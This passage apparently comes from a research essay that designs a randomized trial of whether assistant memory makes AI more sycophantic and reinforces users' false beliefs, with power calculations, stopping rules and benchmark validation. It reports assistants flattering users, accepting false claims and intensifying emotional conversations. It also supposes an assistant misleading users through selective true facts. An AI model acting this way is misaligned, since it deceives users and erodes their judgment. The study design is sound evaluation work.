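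Asking about the same claims 26 times a year could also prompt people to look them up. Researchers could test this by asking about a random half of the claims only at the start and end of the study.

Reliance is better measured by what people do than by what they report. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to suggest new uses for a household item and told them that plausible suggestions would help them earn a bonus. The AI offered some impossible ideas, and the researchers counted how many each person accepted. The memory group accepted no more of these than the group without personal information. Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did so after a month. This measures attachment more than reliance, but it also requires participants to give something up, in this case time.

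After a year, the company switches memory off for everybody, and the researchers ask the same questions a month later. If users who had memory are still more confident in their false beliefs, the harm has outlasted the feature. Users should also answer some questions without any AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged the truth of information before, during and after getting help from a chatbot, in three sessions over four weeks. The chatbot still helped in the last week, but the accuracy of people's judgments after the help ended fell by 7.7 percentage points from each session to the next. Tiredness within a session may explain part of the drop. A trial that tested people only while they had the assistant would have missed the decline.

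### Reading the results

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The copy accepts false claims or bad excuses more often with the user's memory than with an empty one | Memory makes the assistant more sycophantic |
| Users with memory on become surer of their false beliefs than users with memory off | Memory leads to belief reinforcement |
| The difference in harmful answers between the user's memory and an empty one grows from date to date | Safety erosion |

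If the copies become more sycophantic but users' beliefs don't change, users may be ignoring the flattery or correcting it with other sources. If users' beliefs change but the copies don't become more sycophantic, the questions may not have covered the relevant subjects, or the assistant may be misleading users by choosing which true facts to present. Researchers could then check whether users became surer mainly of the claims they had discussed with the assistant.

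The trial would not detect belief reinforcement that happens equally with and without memory. Detecting it would require a fourth group without an assistant, like the one in the three-week study of sycophancy, but few people would give up their assistant for a year.

Researchers should report the benefits of memory alongside the harms. They should record whether memory saves users time, helps them finish tasks, makes them more confident in true claims, and leads the assistant to warn them about an allergy or a drug interaction. A company might reasonably accept a small increase in flattery if memory also prevented dangerous advice, but it would need to measure both effects first.

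### How many people

Suppose the main outcome is whether a user ends the year at least 20 points surer of a false claim that they already believed. Without memory, this happens to 20% of users, and researchers want to detect a rise to 27%. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ is 0.20 and $p_1$ is 0.27. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The value of $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a rise this large if it exists. This gives

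$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.357}{0.0049} \approx 570$$

Many people will leave within a year. If only 37% stay, as in the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, each group must start with about 1,540 people, or 4,620 in total. Small changes to the plan can raise these numbers substantially.

| Plan | Per group, if everyone stays | Per group, if 37% stay |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 20% to 27% | 570 | 1,540 |
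| The same, with a stricter test because two versions are each compared with memory off | 690 | 1,870 |
| The same as the first row, but a fifth of the memory group switch memory off | 880 | 2,360 |
| Detect a rise from 20% to 23.5% | 2,180 | 5,870 |

Recruiting more people makes up for the lost numbers but doesn't remove the bias. The 7-point rise among the 37% who stay would average out to zero across the whole group if, among the people who left, the outcome was 4.1 points less common with memory than without it. Researchers should therefore keep surveying people who stop using the assistant, which is possible since the belief questions don't require it. They should also analyze all participants in the groups they were originally assigned to. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did this when 15.7% of their AI users failed to complete all the sessions, whereas Akbulut and colleagues reported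 only on people who finished.

Rare harms such as psychosis need a different calculation. If a study of $n$ people finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. This is the rule of three, and it comes from asking which rate would produce no cases 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a study finds no cases among 3,000 users, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. Among the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in 2025, that would be 500,000 people. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a study would have to find no cases among 30,000 users.

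Showing that memory causes the harm takes even more people. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would require about 23,500 people per group, by the formula above. A trial with 4,620 participants could study common changes in belief, but rare disasters would have to be studied in the logs of many more users, where causes are harder to establish.

### Obstacles

An assistant is unlikely to stay the same during a year-long study. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had changed its models during their survey. Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem by running an open model themselves, but keeping the same model for a year might drive participants to a competitor. Letting the company update the assistant would be more practical, provided that every group gets each update on the same day. The comparison between groups would still be fair, although the results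 would describe the effects of memory across several models. Researchers should also ask participants about their use of other chatbots, as Akbulut and colleagues did, since a participant with memory turned off could use another chatbot with memory.

**Consent.** People can't properly agree to have a memory copied if they don't know what is in it. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which most ChatGPT users found that its memory had not kept what they expected. Participants should therefore see their memory file before they join and be able to delete entries. But telling them that the study is about flattery could make them watch for it. Researchers could instead tell them beforehand that it compares versions of memory and may affect their opinions, then explain it fully at the end. Akbulut and colleagues explained their study afterwards and let participants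 have their data removed.

The trial is easier to justify than one that assigns people to a flattering chatbot, because every participant gets a version that a company might offer anyway. It still needs safeguards. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that their model sometimes intensified emotional conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main study. Kirk and colleagues gave participants weekly educational material about the topics they discussed.

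**Stopping rules.** If a participant shows signs of mania or suicidal thoughts, the staff should switch off memory and offer human help, whichever group the person is in. A separate board should decide whether to stop the whole trial. The board needs a rule written in advance, because frequent checks make false alarms more likely. Ten checks of steadily accumulating data, each at the 5% level, have about a 19% chance of finding a difference when none exists. Stricter limits for the early checks solve this, but they also make the board slower to react to a moderate harm.

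A memory file may contain private details about people who never agreed to take part, and an answer based on it can reveal them. The company could run the copies and an automatic grader on its own systems and release only the scores. Outside researchers would then have to trust the grader, so they should be allowed to check a sample of answers based on the files of participants who consent. The company should hide which version produced each answer from both the grader and the researchers.

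Outsiders can't copy a deployed assistant without the company's help. They can still run half of the trial by paying participants to turn the memory setting on or off in their own accounts, then surveying the participants' beliefs. Some would change the setting back, so the table includes a plan in which a fifth of the group do so.

A company could also randomize whether its system uses a stored memory, which *Causal Memory Policy* proposes as a way to learn whether the memory helps. Randomizing this for each message would show how one memory changes one answer and would require far fewer people. But users remember earlier conversations even when the assistant doesn't draw on them, so this method can't isolate how months of using an assistant with memory affect their beliefs.

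Friends, news and illness also change what people believe. Random assignment can still show that memory raised the rate of a bad outcome from 20% to 27%, but it can't identify the people affected. Of every 27 users with the bad outcome, about 20 would have had it anyway, and the data wouldn't show which ones.

When a trial measures many outcomes, some differences will also appear by chance. If memory has no effect on any of 20 outcomes, testing each at the 5% level will still produce one false positive on average. Researchers should name one or two main outcomes beforehand and treat the rest as suggestions for later studies. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues point out that a trial of individuals still misses changes in society as a whole. For example, if millions of people bring fewer disagreements to their friends, this also affects friends who don't use an assistant.

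### Checking cheap tests against people

No company will run a year-long trial for every update. But Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues argue that once an experiment with people has linked a model's behavior to an effect, a cheap test of that behavior can replace further experiments. Medical researchers similarly measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes.

To check a cheap test, researchers could take several versions of an assistant, score each on the test, and randomly assign people to them. Suppose the test measures how often an assistant accepts a false claim, and the trial measures how much surer users become of their false beliefs after three months. Five versions give these invented results:

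| Version | False claims accepted | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1 point |
| B | 10% | 2 points |
| C | 15% | 2 points |
| D | 25% | 5 points |
| E | 30% | 6 points |

A straight line through these results predicts a rise of 3.8 points for a version that accepts 20% of false claims. The researchers write down this prediction, then test a sixth version that accepts 20% on new people. A rise of about 4 points would support the benchmark. A rise of 9 would mean that something the benchmark doesn't measure also matters, such as how warmly the assistant agrees.

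The number of versions limits this method more than the number of people does. With 10,000 people but only two versions, researchers would have two data points, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Some versions should differ only in memory, because a test that ranks different companies' models correctly might still fail to detect the effect of memory.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows why the check is necessary. As they made the model friendlier, its score on a sycophancy benchmark kept rising, but users' attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness. Anyone using the benchmark to predict attachment would have picked the wrong version as the riskiest. The benchmark might still predict how much more confident users become in their own false beliefs, but the published results don't cover that.

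A validated test can also stop working. If a developer trains a model on the test, the score may improve without any benefit to users. People may also become more skeptical of assistants, or start using them for different things. Repeating the comparison with people every year or two, using a few new versions, would show whether the test still works.

### What a release test can use now

In the meantime, a developer can measure how memory changes the answers by asking a new assistant the same factual, moral and safety questions with realistic memories, with an empty memory and with another user's memory. The developer can also check whether the assistant leaves out warnings, and whether it corrects itself after agreeing with a false claim several times. The developer should decide before the test how large an increase in bad answers would block the release. By the rule of three, an assistant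 with no failures in 300 questions could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%, and that limit applies only to questions like those in the test.

In a release test, a high fit score or a successful A/B test shouldn't count as evidence that memory is safe, because users may prefer a sycophantic model. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Changes in a simulated user's confidence also can't show what will happen to real users' beliefs.

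Companies often introduce new features gradually, so they could start collecting the missing evidence with little extra effort. If a company picks at random who gets a new memory feature first, the people still waiting are a comparison group. The company could survey consenting users in both groups about their beliefs before the launch, and again just before everyone else gets the feature. Comparing the groups would measure any effect on beliefs over the first weeks or months of use.
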